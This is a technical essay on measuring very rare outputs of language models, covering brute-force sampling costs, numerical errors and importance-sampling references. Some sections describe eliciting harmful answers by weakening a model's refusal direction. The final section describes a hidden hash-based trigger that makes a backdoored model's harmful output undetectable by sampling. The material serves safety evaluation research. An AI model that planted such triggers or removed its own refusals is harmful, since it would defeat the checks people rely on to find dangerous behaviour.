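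These errors would largely average out for a target that many combinations of common tokens can produce. But if a target appears only when one very rare token comes last, the estimate of its probability would include that token's full error. An importance sampler could then look wrong when it was right, because it weights each input by its probability under the written rule, not by how often the generator produces it.

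Whether this affects the published values depends on how rare the input tokens are. Several of Wu and Hilton's distributions use token frequencies from real text. If those frequencies come from simple counts, the lowest possible one is one divided by the number of tokens in the text, so a frequency below 2^-24 requires more than 16.8 million tokens. With less text, every token would get at least one grid point, though the probabilities of the rarest tokens could still be off by tens of percent.

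PyTorch's function for drawing from a list of probabilities, *torch.multinomial*, has also had problems. One of its methods adds up the probabilities in parallel, and according to a note on a 2021 fix, *Fix multinomial CUDA misalignment and non-deterministic behavior (#55364)*, the running total may not rise steadily even in single precision. In the forum thread *Torch.multinomial with generator is not determinstic under certain conditions*, a user drew 1,000 samples from a million categories and repeated this 1,000 times with the same seed, the number that sets the generator's starting point. For 11 of the 1,000 samples, some repetitions gave a neighbouring category. Such rare swaps would hardly change the frequencies, but a saved seed may not recreate exactly the same inputs.

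Another fault could limit a run's precision, however long the run lasted. *Duplicate results due to lack of entropy using multinomial without replacement?*, by jeffc, reports using PyTorch's multinomial function to shuffle the 26 letters of the alphabet and getting a repeat after 31,869 shuffles, although there are about 4 × 10^26 possible orders. The function seeded a second generator with a single 32-bit number, so each call had only about four billion possible results. The fault affected draws without replacement on CPUs, but PyTorch's *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial (#86342)* sends requests for a single token down the same fast path.

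If a program made one such call for each input, it could produce at most 2^32 different inputs. These would amount to one fixed random sample that further runs would only repeat, so the relative standard error at a probability of 10^-9 could never fall below about 48%. Drawing thousands of inputs per call would largely avoid this. Frank points out in *Bug in torch.multinomial* that quick tests don't reveal such faults, and that a medium-sized computation can now go through all 2^32 possibilities.

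### Checking a reference run

Wu and Hilton give batch sizes for their estimators, but they don't report the batch size, number format or random number generator of their reference runs. TransformerLens loads models in single precision by default, and if they kept that setting, rounding error should be negligible. Readers can't tell from the public code alone which hardware and library version produced the published numbers.

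To check for rounding errors, researchers could save the inputs that produced each target and rerun them in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits. The 256 targets for one model and distribution have at most 11 million hits in total, so storing these inputs at two bytes per token would take less than a gigabyte.

Rechecking only the recorded hits would find false hits, where rounding moved the target token into first place, but not missed hits, where rounding moved it into second, because those inputs were never recorded. Suppose a token has 100 recorded hits, four of them false, and rounding caused four others to be missed. The errors cancel, so the count of 100 is correct. Removing only the false hits would lower it to 96 and make the reference less accurate.

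The program therefore also needs to save near misses, the inputs on which the target came within a small distance of the highest logit. If no logit changes by more than ε, the argmax can change only when the gap is at most about 2ε, a standard bound that Chu and colleagues use to choose where to start looking. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed changes in the gap of up to 0.13 in half precision, so 0.15 would be a reasonable first cut-off. With c = 0.3, the program would then save about 65 near misses for every 100 hits. The largest change may be greater over billions of inputs, so if near misses close to the cut-off turn into hits, the cut-off is too low. Since the targets are chosen only after the count, saving their near misses would probably take a second run.

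The recheck should rerun the whole model. Du and colleagues recomputed only the final logits in single precision when the top two logits were close, which raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from earlier in the model dominated.

Repeating the run with an independent seed would test whether the samples are as independent as the error formula assumes. If a target has K₁ hits in one run and K₂ in the other, then

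(K₁ − K₂)² / (K₁ + K₂)

should average about 1. Over 256 targets with reasonably large counts, the total should be about 256, give or take 23. If each run had accidentally used every input twice, the total would be about 512. One version of this mistake would be visible without a new run. If eight processors had started from the same seed and done equal shares of the work, every hit count would be a multiple of eight, which anyone with the published probabilities can check.

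Repeating the run with a new seed would not reveal rounding errors or a coarse grid of random numbers, since both runs would share them. A program can test the grid by drawing tokens without running the model and comparing their frequencies with the probabilities the sampling rule specifies. A token with a probability of 10^-8 should appear about 43 times in 2^32 draws. If the random numbers had steps of 2^-24, it would appear either never or about 256 times. Double-precision random numbers, with steps of about 10^-16, would remove this problem.

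Researchers can test the complete sampling program on two-token inputs by comparing its sampled counts with exact probabilities from enumeration. If both methods use the same model code, number format and batch size, a difference larger than sampling error would suggest a mistake in how the program draws or counts inputs. Agreement would not rule out rounding errors, which would affect both results alike.

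## What does brute force cost, and where does it become unaffordable?

Brute-force sampling is cheap for the small models in the benchmark. At late-2026 rental prices, Wu and Hilton's 24 reference runs would cost roughly $400 to $1,100 in total, if the program used the hardware efficiently. The cost grows with model size, text length and the rarity of the event. For a large model that writes long answers, the same kind of measurement could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

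### The cost of one forward pass

Researchers measure computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. They commonly estimate that a forward pass takes two FLOPs per parameter per token, because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum.

The rule needs two corrections for models this small. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers takes almost no arithmetic, since the model only looks up a row. The table that produces the logits does take arithmetic, but the model only needs to use it at the last position. These two tables hold most of the parameters, so counting both at every position would make the estimate about eight times too high.

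Each layer has about 12 × 512² = 3.15 million parameters, and the benchmark's inputs average 29.4 tokens. For the two-layer model this gives

layers: 2 FLOPs × 2 layers × 3.15 million × 29.4 tokens = 370 million

logits: 2 FLOPs × 512 × 48,262 = 49 million

or 419 million FLOPs in total. The attention blocks also compare positions with one another, but at this length that adds only about 1%.

Parulekar and Liu report that the importance sampler ITGIS uses 2.30 × 10^13 FLOPs on forward passes for one target in the two-layer model. For 65,536 passes, the rule gives 2.75 × 10^13, or 2.42 × 10^13 without the logits. It gives 1.5 × 10^13 for the one-layer model and 5.2 × 10^13 for the four-layer model, so the reported figure is closest to the estimate for the two-layer model.

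It also shows that they did not count logits at every position, which would have raised the total to 1.2 × 10^14. Many programs compute them all by default, which in a brute-force run would needlessly multiply the compute by 4.3 for the two-layer model and by seven for the one-layer model.

### The cost of the published runs

The next table multiplies the compute for one pass by 2^32. The estimates assume a graphics processor that does 10^14 useful FLOPs per second and rents for $2.74 an hour.

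| Model | FLOPs per pass | FLOPs per run | Hours per run | Price per run | Price of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.3 × 10^8 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 2.8 | $8 | $61 |
| Two layers | 4.2 × 10^8 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 5.0 | $14 | $110 |
| Four layers | 7.9 × 10^8 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 9.4 | $26 | $206 |

Together, all 24 runs take about 5 × 10^19 FLOPs and 138 hours, and cost about $377. If we instead scale up Parulekar and Liu's figure, a two-layer run takes 1.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, or about four hours.

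The price of $2.74 an hour is for renting Nvidia's H100, a processor common in data centres. It comes from an index of actual transactions in mid-October, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Rental prices sometimes rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly rate on one-year H100 contracts went from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

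The assumed speed of 10^14 FLOPs per second is less certain than the price. It is about a tenth of an H100's bfloat16 peak of roughly 10^15, but it exceeds the peak in ordinary single precision, which is about 6.7 × 10^13. Single precision is probably worth the extra money because it makes rounding errors negligible. At half the single-precision peak, the 24 runs would take about 410 hours and cost $1,100.

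An inefficient program could be far slower. Parulekar and Liu's timings imply that the importance sampler MHIS, which took 132 seconds per target, ran at about 5 × 10^11 FLOPs per second. At that speed, one two-layer reference run would take 40 days. But MHIS is a poor guide to the speed of plain sampling because each of its steps depends on the one before. Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, moves 2,000 internal states at once and reached about 7 × 10^12 FLOPs per second, fast enough to finish the run in three days. Because its inputs are independent, plain sampling can process far larger batches and is easy to divide among processors. A hundred processors would finish in about a hundredth of the time for the same total rent.

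### One run serves every token

A brute-force run measures the whole vocabulary at once in 4.3 billion passes. An importance sampler that uses 65,536 passes per token would need 3.2 billion to cover all 48,262 tokens, or 74% as many. Importance samplers also need gradients, which take a backward pass. Parulekar and Liu's count for MHIS includes backward passes and is three times their count for ITGIS, which includes only forward passes.

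The table compares their figures for the two-layer model with the compute a reference run needs, which is 1.5 × 10^18 FLOPs when counted their way, as in every other row.

| Method | FLOPs per target | 256 targets, relative to a reference run | All 48,262 tokens, relative to a reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 3.3 × 10^12 | 0.06% | 11% |
| ITGIS, forward passes only | 2.3 × 10^13 | 0.4% | 74% |
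| MHIS | 6.9 × 10^13 | 1.2% | 2.2 times |
| GA-AMLS | about 3 × 10^15 | 51% | 96 times |

QLD and GA-AMLS both reuse one set of internal states for every target, and Parulekar and Liu's figures exclude the compute needed to collect that set. Collecting it takes about as much compute as one ITGIS estimate without gradients. Once the set exists, QLD needs only some matrix calculations for each target, so it uses very little compute.

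Estimating the 256 targets for one input distribution with GA-AMLS takes about half as much computation as measuring them by brute force, and the estimates are much less accurate. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the computation required may rule out large sweeps over many tokens. It also affects how to read their comparison of methods, which doesn't hold computation equal. With the computation used for one GA-AMLS estimate, plain sampling could run the two-layer model on about 8.5 million inputs. A token with a probability of 10^-5 would appear about 85 times, giving an error of 11%, and one with a probability of 10^-6 would appear 8 or 9 times, giving an error of 34%. Plain sampling would therefore be the better choice near the top of the selection window, but a token with a probability of 10^-7 would usually appear once or not at all.

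This comparison changes with larger models. GA-AMLS works on the final internal state, so each step computes only the logits, however many layers the model has. In a seven-billion-parameter model such as Meta's Llama 2 7B, the logits take about five times as much arithmetic as in the benchmark's models, while a full forward pass takes about a thousand times as much. If the number of steps stayed the same, one GA-AMLS estimate would take about a hundred-thousandth as much arithmetic as a 2^32 reference run. Nobody has shown that the estimate would be accurate for a model that large. The benchmark's models are small enough to have reference values, but clever methods save little computation at that size.

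### How the cost grows

Since the number of runs needed is 1/(p · e²) for a probability p and a relative standard error e, the total cost is roughly

FLOPs = 2 · (parameters) · (tokens per run) / (p · e²)

Estimating the probability of an event that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much compute for the same relative error, and halving that error takes four times as much. Doubling the number of parameters or tokens doubles the compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the parameters in use count.

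The worked cases below use the same assumptions of 10^14 FLOPs per second and $2.74 an hour. The last column gives the compute relative to the 3.1 × 10^23 FLOPs used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. An error of 48% at a probability of 10^-9 corresponds to 2^32 runs, the number used in the published benchmark.

| Model and output | Probability | Error | FLOPs | H100 hours | Price | Relative to training GPT-3 |
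|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, one token | 10^-9 | 48% | 1.8 × 10^18 | 5 | $14 | 0.0006% |
| Two layers, one token | 10^-9 | 10% | 4.2 × 10^19 | 116 | $320 | 0.013% |
| Two layers, one token | 10^-12 | 10% | 4.2 × 10^22 | 116,000 | $320,000 | 13% |
| 7 billion parameters, one token | 10^-9 | 48% | 1.8 × 10^21 | 4,900 | $13,000 | 0.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, one token | 10^-9 | 10% | 4.1 × 10^22 | 114,000 | $310,000 | 13% |
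| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens | 10^-9 | 48% | 6.0 × 10^22 | 167,000 | $460,000 | 19% |
| 405 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens | 10^-9 | 48% | 3.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 million | $26 million | 11 times |
| 405 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens | 10^-9 | 10% | 8.1 × 10^25 | 225 million | $620 million | 260 times |

Measuring a one-in-a-trillion probability on the two-layer model takes almost the same compute as measuring a one-in-a-billion probability on the seven-billion-parameter model. The rarer event needs a thousand times as many passes, but each pass through the smaller model takes about a thousandth of the arithmetic.

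The compute used to train the model under test may be a more natural comparison. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on two trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs. Measuring a single-token probability of 10^-9 in that model to within 10% would take about half as many. The largest case in the table uses Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta reports took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. Computing the reference value for that case would take about twice as many.

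The prices for the seven-billion-parameter model may be overestimates when it outputs one token, because large models tend to use a processor more efficiently than small ones. Meta reported about 4 × 10^14 FLOPs per second on each H100 while training the 405-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the $310,000 measurement would cost under $80,000.

### Saving work on the beginnings

If the tokens are independent, a program can avoid some of this computation by reusing its work on shared beginnings, as in exhaustive enumeration. It processes a random beginning once and then tries several random final tokens after it. For each extra ending, the model only has to process one more position and compute one more set of logits, instead of running a whole forward pass.

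With ten endings per beginning, the seven-billion-parameter model needs about 5.4 × 10^11 FLOPs for ten inputs instead of 4.1 × 10^12, nearly eight times fewer. But the ten inputs are no longer independent. If the last token decides whether the target appears, they give about as much information as ten separate inputs. If the beginning decides it, all ten succeed or fail together, so they give only as much information as one input while using 1.3 times the compute.

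That is a small loss to risk for a possible eightfold reduction in compute. In the two-layer model, the logits take a larger share of the compute, so using ten endings reduces it by a factor of 4.3 at most and could instead multiply the compute per useful input by 2.3. In either case, the hit count alone would no longer give the error, so the program would have to record how many hits came from each beginning and calculate the error from the variation between beginnings.

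This wouldn't help with the colon distribution, where every input ends with the same token, unless the program varied the token before it. It would also help little with long answers, because the model can process a prompt once for all its answers but has to generate each answer separately.

### What a given budget can measure

These costs all grow smoothly, so brute force does not suddenly become unaffordable at a particular model size. Researchers can measure rarer events with more money. The next table gives the lowest probability they could measure to within 10% on each budget, under the same assumptions as before.

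| Budget | Two layers, one token | 7 billion parameters, one token | 405 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3 × 10^-10 | 3 × 10^-7 | 6 × 10^-4 |
| $100,000 | 3 × 10^-12 | 3 × 10^-9 | 6 × 10^-6 |
| $10 million | 3 × 10^-14 | 3 × 10^-11 | 6 × 10^-8 |

If we accept an error of 50% instead of 10%, we can measure events 25 times rarer for the same money. A reference run like Wu and Hilton's, which has large errors for the rarest tokens, would therefore cost about $13,000 per input distribution on a model with seven billion parameters, or about $110,000 for all eight distributions. That is expensive for an academic benchmark, but a well-funded research group could afford it.

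Whether brute force is affordable depends on how often it has to be run. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a paper on models that fail about once in 100,000 answers, describes plain sampling as infeasible under limited compute budgets. Measuring that failure rate to within 10% takes ten million answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $0.54 to $2.70 per million tokens, they would cost $5,400 to $27,000. A company could easily pay this once before a major release, but probably not for every test of every version. Researchers often use far fewer answers. For example, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* uses 100,000 answers as the reference for Qwen 3 4B, which is enough for a 10% error only when the behaviour occurs at least once in a thousand answers.

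### Long answers and the cost of judging them

The token prices come from ModelIndex's *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026), which lists one provider's rates in November. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b cost $0.135 per million tokens read and $0.54 per million written, and Qwen3.8 27B cost $2.70 per million written. At least one other provider charged less for each of its models.

One provider's market prices offer a rough check on the estimates from FLOPs. gpt-oss-120b uses about five billion of its parameters for each token, which at 10^14 FLOPs per second comes to about $0.08 per million tokens. The provider charges nearly twice that for reading and seven times that for writing. Some of the difference is presumably profit and overhead, but writing is also less efficient because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. The estimates for 1,000-token answers could therefore be several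 times too low if the hardware runs no faster than these prices imply.

At these prices, running gpt-oss-120b on 2^32 inputs of benchmark length and generating one token for each would cost about $19,000. Generating 2^32 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2.3 million.

Each answer then has to be checked. If the event is a single target token, checking means comparing two numbers. If the event is "the answer is harmful", a second model has to read all 4.3 billion answers. Using gpt-oss-120b as the judge would add about $0.6 million for reading alone. If the judge wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, that would add another $11.6 million, five times the price of generating the answers. Testing code by running it for one second per answer would take 136 years of processor time. Human judges who spent ten seconds on each answer would need about 6,000 working years.

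A filter that takes less compute than the judge could reduce the amount of judging by passing on only suspicious answers. If it passed one in 10,000, the judge would evaluate 430,000 answers instead of 4.3 billion. But the final count would omit every harmful answer that the filter missed, and estimating how many it missed would require judging rejected answers. If about one in a billion answers overall is harmful, a sample of a few million rejected answers would almost certainly contain no harmful ones, even if the filter had missed half of all harmful answers.

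Forward passes may not be the main obstacle for companies with very popular models. Angell and colleagues note that people query such models billions of times a day, about as many times as one reference run requires. These companies already pay to generate that many answers. But users' queries don't come from a specified distribution, so the measured frequency would describe one period of use and not a fixed benchmark. The company would also still have to judge every answer.

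## What serves as a reference when brute force is out of reach?

Researchers who work on larger models usually compare their estimates with plain sampling too, but they can draw far fewer samples than Wu and Hilton did on small transformers. For harmful answers from chat models, the lowest reference probabilities are about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Estimates for rarer events have only indirect support, such as longer runs of the same estimator, agreement between methods, or accuracy on more common events.

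Two groups got further by choosing simpler models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used a small model that writes children's stories. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) used networks with random weights. The table shows how far each reference reaches. Plain sampling needs at least one hit to detect an event, and 100 hits to estimate its probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

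| Study | Model | Reference sample | Probability at one hit | Probability at 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Transformers with one to four layers | 2^32 inputs per distribution | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 2.3 × 10^-8 |
| Angell and colleagues | Five chat models, 1 to 14 billion parameters | 10,000 answers per prompt | 10^-4 | 10^-2 |
| Qwen 3 4B study | Qwen 3 4B | 100,000 answers per prompt | 10^-5 | 10^-3 |
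| Jones and colleagues | Claude models | Up to 90,000 prompts | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-3 |
| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | 4.2 million completions | 2.4 × 10^-7 | 2.4 × 10^-5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Random networks with four hidden layers | 2^34 inputs | 5.8 × 10^-11 | 5.8 × 10^-9 |

### Harmful answers from chat models

Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse such requests, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five models, about 15.7 million answers in total. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with argmax decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 sampled answers per request.

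The estimator needs only 500 to 1,000 answers per request. It draws them from a steered copy of the model, made by weakening the direction in the model's internal state associated with refusing. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. To keep these weights from varying too much, the researchers can blend the two models' next-token probabilities or let the original model take over after the first few tokens. Most of the estimates were close to the values from 10,000 plain samples.

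However, this comparison leaves out every request for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, that removes 82% of the requests and leaves 56. The remaining reference values are imprecise at the low end, since a single hit gives a reference of 10^-4 with a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. They also have the same selection bias as the small-model benchmark. A request with a true probability of 2 × 10^-5 gets at least one hit in 18% of runs, and its reference value is then at least five times too high, so an accurate estimate would look at least five times too low.

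The excluded requests could also have been used to test estimates. If a request produces no hits in 10,000 answers, the 95% upper bound on its hit probability is 3 × 10^-4, so an estimate of 1% would almost certainly be wrong.

The lowest non-zero estimate in a table of examples is 5 × 10^-12, for Phi-4's answers to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. This is 20 million times smaller than the smallest non-zero reference value. One rewording of the question raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10^-3, which is high enough to check by plain sampling. Angell and colleagues report that plain sampling found harmful answers sooner for the rewordings with the highest estimates, which supports the high estimates but not the very low ones.

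The Qwen 3 4B study blended the model's logits with those of a copy whose refusal direction had been removed. It measured how often various blends complied with harmful requests, then extrapolated to the unblended model. The test used only prompts that got no compliant answer in 100 attempts, and the reference was whether each prompt got at least one in 100,000 attempts. The method separated the prompts that did from those that didn't as well as plain sampling, while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

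This tests the ranking of the prompts, not the accuracy of the probabilities. A method could separate the groups perfectly even if every estimate were 100 times too low. Some of the labels also depend on chance, because a prompt with a true probability of 10^-5 has a 63% chance of landing in the first group and a 37% chance of landing in the second.

### Forecasts tested on held-out prompts

Jones and colleagues ask what the most dangerous prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than its developers tested. For each test prompt they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that among the highest scores

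ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 prompts, then use the line to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000.

To test this, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and compared the forecasts with the actual maximum among held-out prompts. Across four Claude models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

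In most of these tests, the behaviour was writing one fixed sentence of instructions. A single forward pass gives the probability of each token in the sentence, and the product of these is the probability of the whole sentence. This reference has no sampling error, however small the probability. But it counts only that exact wording, so it is a lower bound on the chance that the model gives the instructions in some form.

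A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key word as a hit. It used 10,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each, or 500 answers where hits were scarce, so the smallest non-zero estimate for a prompt was 1/100 or 1/500. The forecasts of the maximum were off by only 0.17 powers of ten on average, but they were for prompts that elicited the behaviour fairly often.

Some forecasts covered 500,000 prompts, which the researchers simulated by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. Any kind of prompt missing from the original set was therefore also missing from the larger one. The researchers acknowledge that all their simulated deployments were small enough to serve as evaluation sets, and that a reference at real deployment scale would be too expensive.

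### Rare stories and the 10^8-fold gain

Dorman and colleagues gave TinyStories-8M a 16-token opening about a rhinoceros in a forest and had it write the next 100 tokens. One of their questions was how often the result would be hard to read. They measured this with the automated readability index:

4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43

A score of 1 suits a child of five or six, and a score of 14 a university student. To reach the rare high scores, they sampled from an altered distribution,

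p_λ(x) = p(x) · e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ)

where p(x) is the model's own probability of completion x, φ(x) is its score, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours text that is hard to read.

A program can't draw from this distribution directly, so it revises one completion over and over:

1. Cut the current completion at a random position and keep the part before the cut.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
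3. Accept the new version if it fits the bias at least as well as the old one. Otherwise, accept it with probability e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)).

In an example from the group's conference talk, the current text is "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26. A proposed version ending in "radiant and cloudy" scores 0.91. The program would accept this step towards easier text with probability 0.87, which corresponds to a λ of about −0.1.

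They ran ten strengths of bias in each direction, increasing the strength gradually. They discarded the first tenth of the steps at each strength, along with any strength at which separate chains of revisions disagreed. This left about seven million completions, to which they added 200,000 drawn directly from the model. They then weighted each completion to undo the bias. The weights depend on the unknown values of Z(λ), which they estimated from the overlap between the distributions using a standard method from computational chemistry. The absolute scale of the rarest estimates therefore depends on a series of overlaps that starts at ordinary stories, and an error at one overlap would affect all the estimates beyond it.

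For comparison, Dorman and colleagues also sampled 4.2 million completions directly, using about the same number of generated tokens. The two methods overlap for score ranges with a probability above roughly 2 × 10^-7, where direct sampling has hits. Below that, only the biased samples provide estimates. Dorman and colleagues plot both sets of estimates together but do not quantify how closely they agree.

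The claimed 10^8-fold gain comes from the talk, where Dorman and colleagues compared their lowest estimates, about 10^-14, with roughly 10^6 samples. Direct sampling would need about 10^14 completions to produce one story that rare on average, and 10^14 divided by 10^6 is 10^8. The figure compares how small a probability each method can estimate. It doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody has a reference value at 10^-14. It may also be too high. The paper's results took about eight million biased completions for each score, which would reduce the ratio to about 10^7. Successive completions also share much of their text, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

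The remaining checks compare the method's results only with each other. When the researchers compared their results with those from half as many steps, some of the estimates for the rarest outputs changed by nearly their full value. They conclude that these estimates are "likely of the right order of magnitude". Strongly biased chains often got stuck in repetitive text, such as a name that continued with "ru" repeated dozens of times. If every chain got stuck in the same kind of text, the chains would agree with one another but miss other kinds of unreadable story.

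A much stronger check seems feasible. Generating 2^32 completions from a model this small would take on the order of 10^19 FLOPs, a few times as much as the largest run in the small-transformer benchmark. This would extend the reference probabilities from about 10^-7 down to below 10^-9.

The method also needs a score that changes gradually. Dorman and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no event such as "the answer is unsafe" gives the program no direction to follow, and they suggest biasing towards a graded substitute, such as the number of suspicious words. For a single target token, the score could be the gap between its logit and the highest other logit.

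### Networks with random weights

The strongest reference in these studies comes from Wu and colleagues, but it is for a much simpler kind of network. (This is a different Wu from the first author of the small-transformer benchmark, though Hilton is an author of both papers.) The networks in this study have 256 neurons per layer and random weights, and their inputs are normally distributed random numbers. The rare event is that a neuron in the last hidden layer receives a value above 3.

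Their estimator extends covariance propagation, the baseline method in WhestBench, to third-order statistics of the neurons' values. It runs no inputs and uses about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes. With that budget, plain sampling becomes useless below a probability of about 1/5,695. At probabilities 100 times below that limit, around 2 × 10^-6, the estimator's relative error was still under 30%. It did better than every alternative they tried down to probabilities of around 2 × 10^-8, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit.

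The reference values come from 2^34 (about 17 billion) random inputs. An output with probability 2 × 10^-8 appears about 340 times in that sample, which gives an error of 5%, small enough to judge an estimator with an error of 30%. This brute-force check is as good as Wu and Hilton's and covers similarly rare events.

It can't show whether the method would work on a trained language model. Parulekar and Liu point out that the guarantees and experiments apply only to random networks and to inputs with a simple formula. Training gives the weights structure that the calculation doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues expect that handling this structure will require information about how training produced it.

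### Running an unbiased estimator for longer

Even a very long run of an importance sampler can give the wrong answer, so it is not a reliable substitute for brute force. The sampler is correct on average over all possible runs, but that average can depend on events that almost no single run contains. For example, if a model gives two kinds of harmful answer and the steered copy used for sampling readily produces only one of them, a run can miss the other kind and underestimate the total probability of a harmful answer.

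| Kind of answer | Probability, original model | Probability, steered model | Weight of each hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^-6 | 10^-1 | 10^-5 |
| B | 10^-5 | 10^-7 | 100 |

The true probability of a harmful answer is 1.1 × 10^-5. A run of 1,000 steered samples contains about 100 answers of kind A and almost certainly none of kind B, so it gives an estimate of about 10^-6, which is 11 times too low. About one run in 10,000 contains an answer of kind B, and its estimate is then about 0.1. No single run gives an estimate close to the true probability, although the average over all runs is correct.

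A run 1,000 times as long would still have a 90% chance of missing kind B. Its apparent error would shrink to about 0.3%, so its estimate would look like an excellent reference value. A million plain samples would contain about ten answers of kind B.

A limit on the importance weights provides some protection against overlooking harmful answers. If no weight can exceed W, a group of harmful answers that never appears in N samples has a probability of at most about 3W/N, with 95% confidence. Plain sampling has W = 1, and no importance sampler can have a lower limit, because the weights average 1. Ruling out a missed group therefore takes at least as many samples as it would with plain sampling. Angell and colleagues' blending limits the weights, but with equal shares of the two models, the limit doubles with each blended token, reaching 32 after five tokens and about 10^30 after 100.

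Using an estimator as its own reference can hide errors in another way. Angell and colleagues split 7,725 reworded requests into two groups and used the estimates for one to predict the highest harm probability in the other. The predictions were accurate, but the values in both groups came from the same importance sampler, so the comparison would not have revealed an error that affected both groups equally.

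### Agreement between methods

Two methods can agree because both miss the same outputs. For example, if two importance samplers both return zero for a target in the small-transformer benchmark, they agree, but both are wrong. Every target appeared in the reference run, so its probability is above zero.

Agreement between methods is better evidence when they would fail for different reasons. The recombination method's errors come from its independence assumption, while an importance sampler can err by failing to find the relevant inputs, so if both gave about the same non-zero probability, a coincidence would be fairly unlikely. The estimators for chat models are less independent than they look, because the steered models and the Qwen blends both rely on weakening refusal. Both could miss harmful answers unrelated to refusal, such as malicious code that a model writes only when a certain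 name appears in the prompt.

### Extrapolating from common events

Researchers can also check a method on events common enough for plain sampling to estimate, and assume that it stays accurate for rarer ones. This assumption can fail badly, as it does in the two- and four-layer models of the small-transformer benchmark. A researcher who compared symmetric losses on only the most common targets there would choose the recombination method over Parulekar and Liu's, although recombination does much worse on the rarest targets.

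A trend can fail in the same way if a second cause dominates in the tail. Suppose a model's rate of compliance with a harmful request would fall steadily from nearly 1 to 10^-7 as researchers blend out the copy that never refuses, but a separate flaw adds 10^-5 at every point. With 100 answers per blend, they can measure only rates of about 1% or more, where the flaw contributes at most a thousandth of the total. The fitted line would match those measurements but predict a final rate of 10^-7, about 100 times too low. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have a similar weakness. If one prompt in a million contains a phrase that reliably triggers the behaviour, the ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts will probably not reflect the phrase's effect.

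### When no search can find a hit

Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular output, and trying inputs one by one would take about 2^256, or 10^77, attempts. An importance sampler would find no such input and return zero. But treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of the probability, 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

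This reasoning holds only if there are enough possible inputs. With far more than 2^256 equally likely inputs, nearly every output should have a probability very close to 2^-256. If there were only 2^200, nearly every output would be impossible, and the few possible ones would each have a probability of about 2^-200. The estimate of 2^-256 would then be right only as an average over all outputs. Researchers could test the reasoning by brute force on a hash shortened to its first 30 bits. A particular 30-bit value should have a probability of about 9 × 10^-10, so it would appear four times on average in 2^32 runs.

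This reasoning can also fail when a model contains a hidden trigger. Suppose someone picks a secret phrase that has a 10^-15 probability of being the whole input, stores its hash in a model, and makes the model produce a harmful output whenever the input's hash matches. A run of 2^32 random inputs has about a four-in-a-million chance of including the phrase. Gradients don't help a search find it, because inputs that resemble the phrase have unrelated hashes. Treating the hash as random gives an estimate of about 10^-77. All three methods give a probability of practically zero, although the true value is 10^-15, and tests on more common outputs show nothing unusual. The methods lack information about how the stored hash was chosen. Wu and colleagues similarly expect that estimates for deliberately constructed networks will require access to the process that selected the weights.
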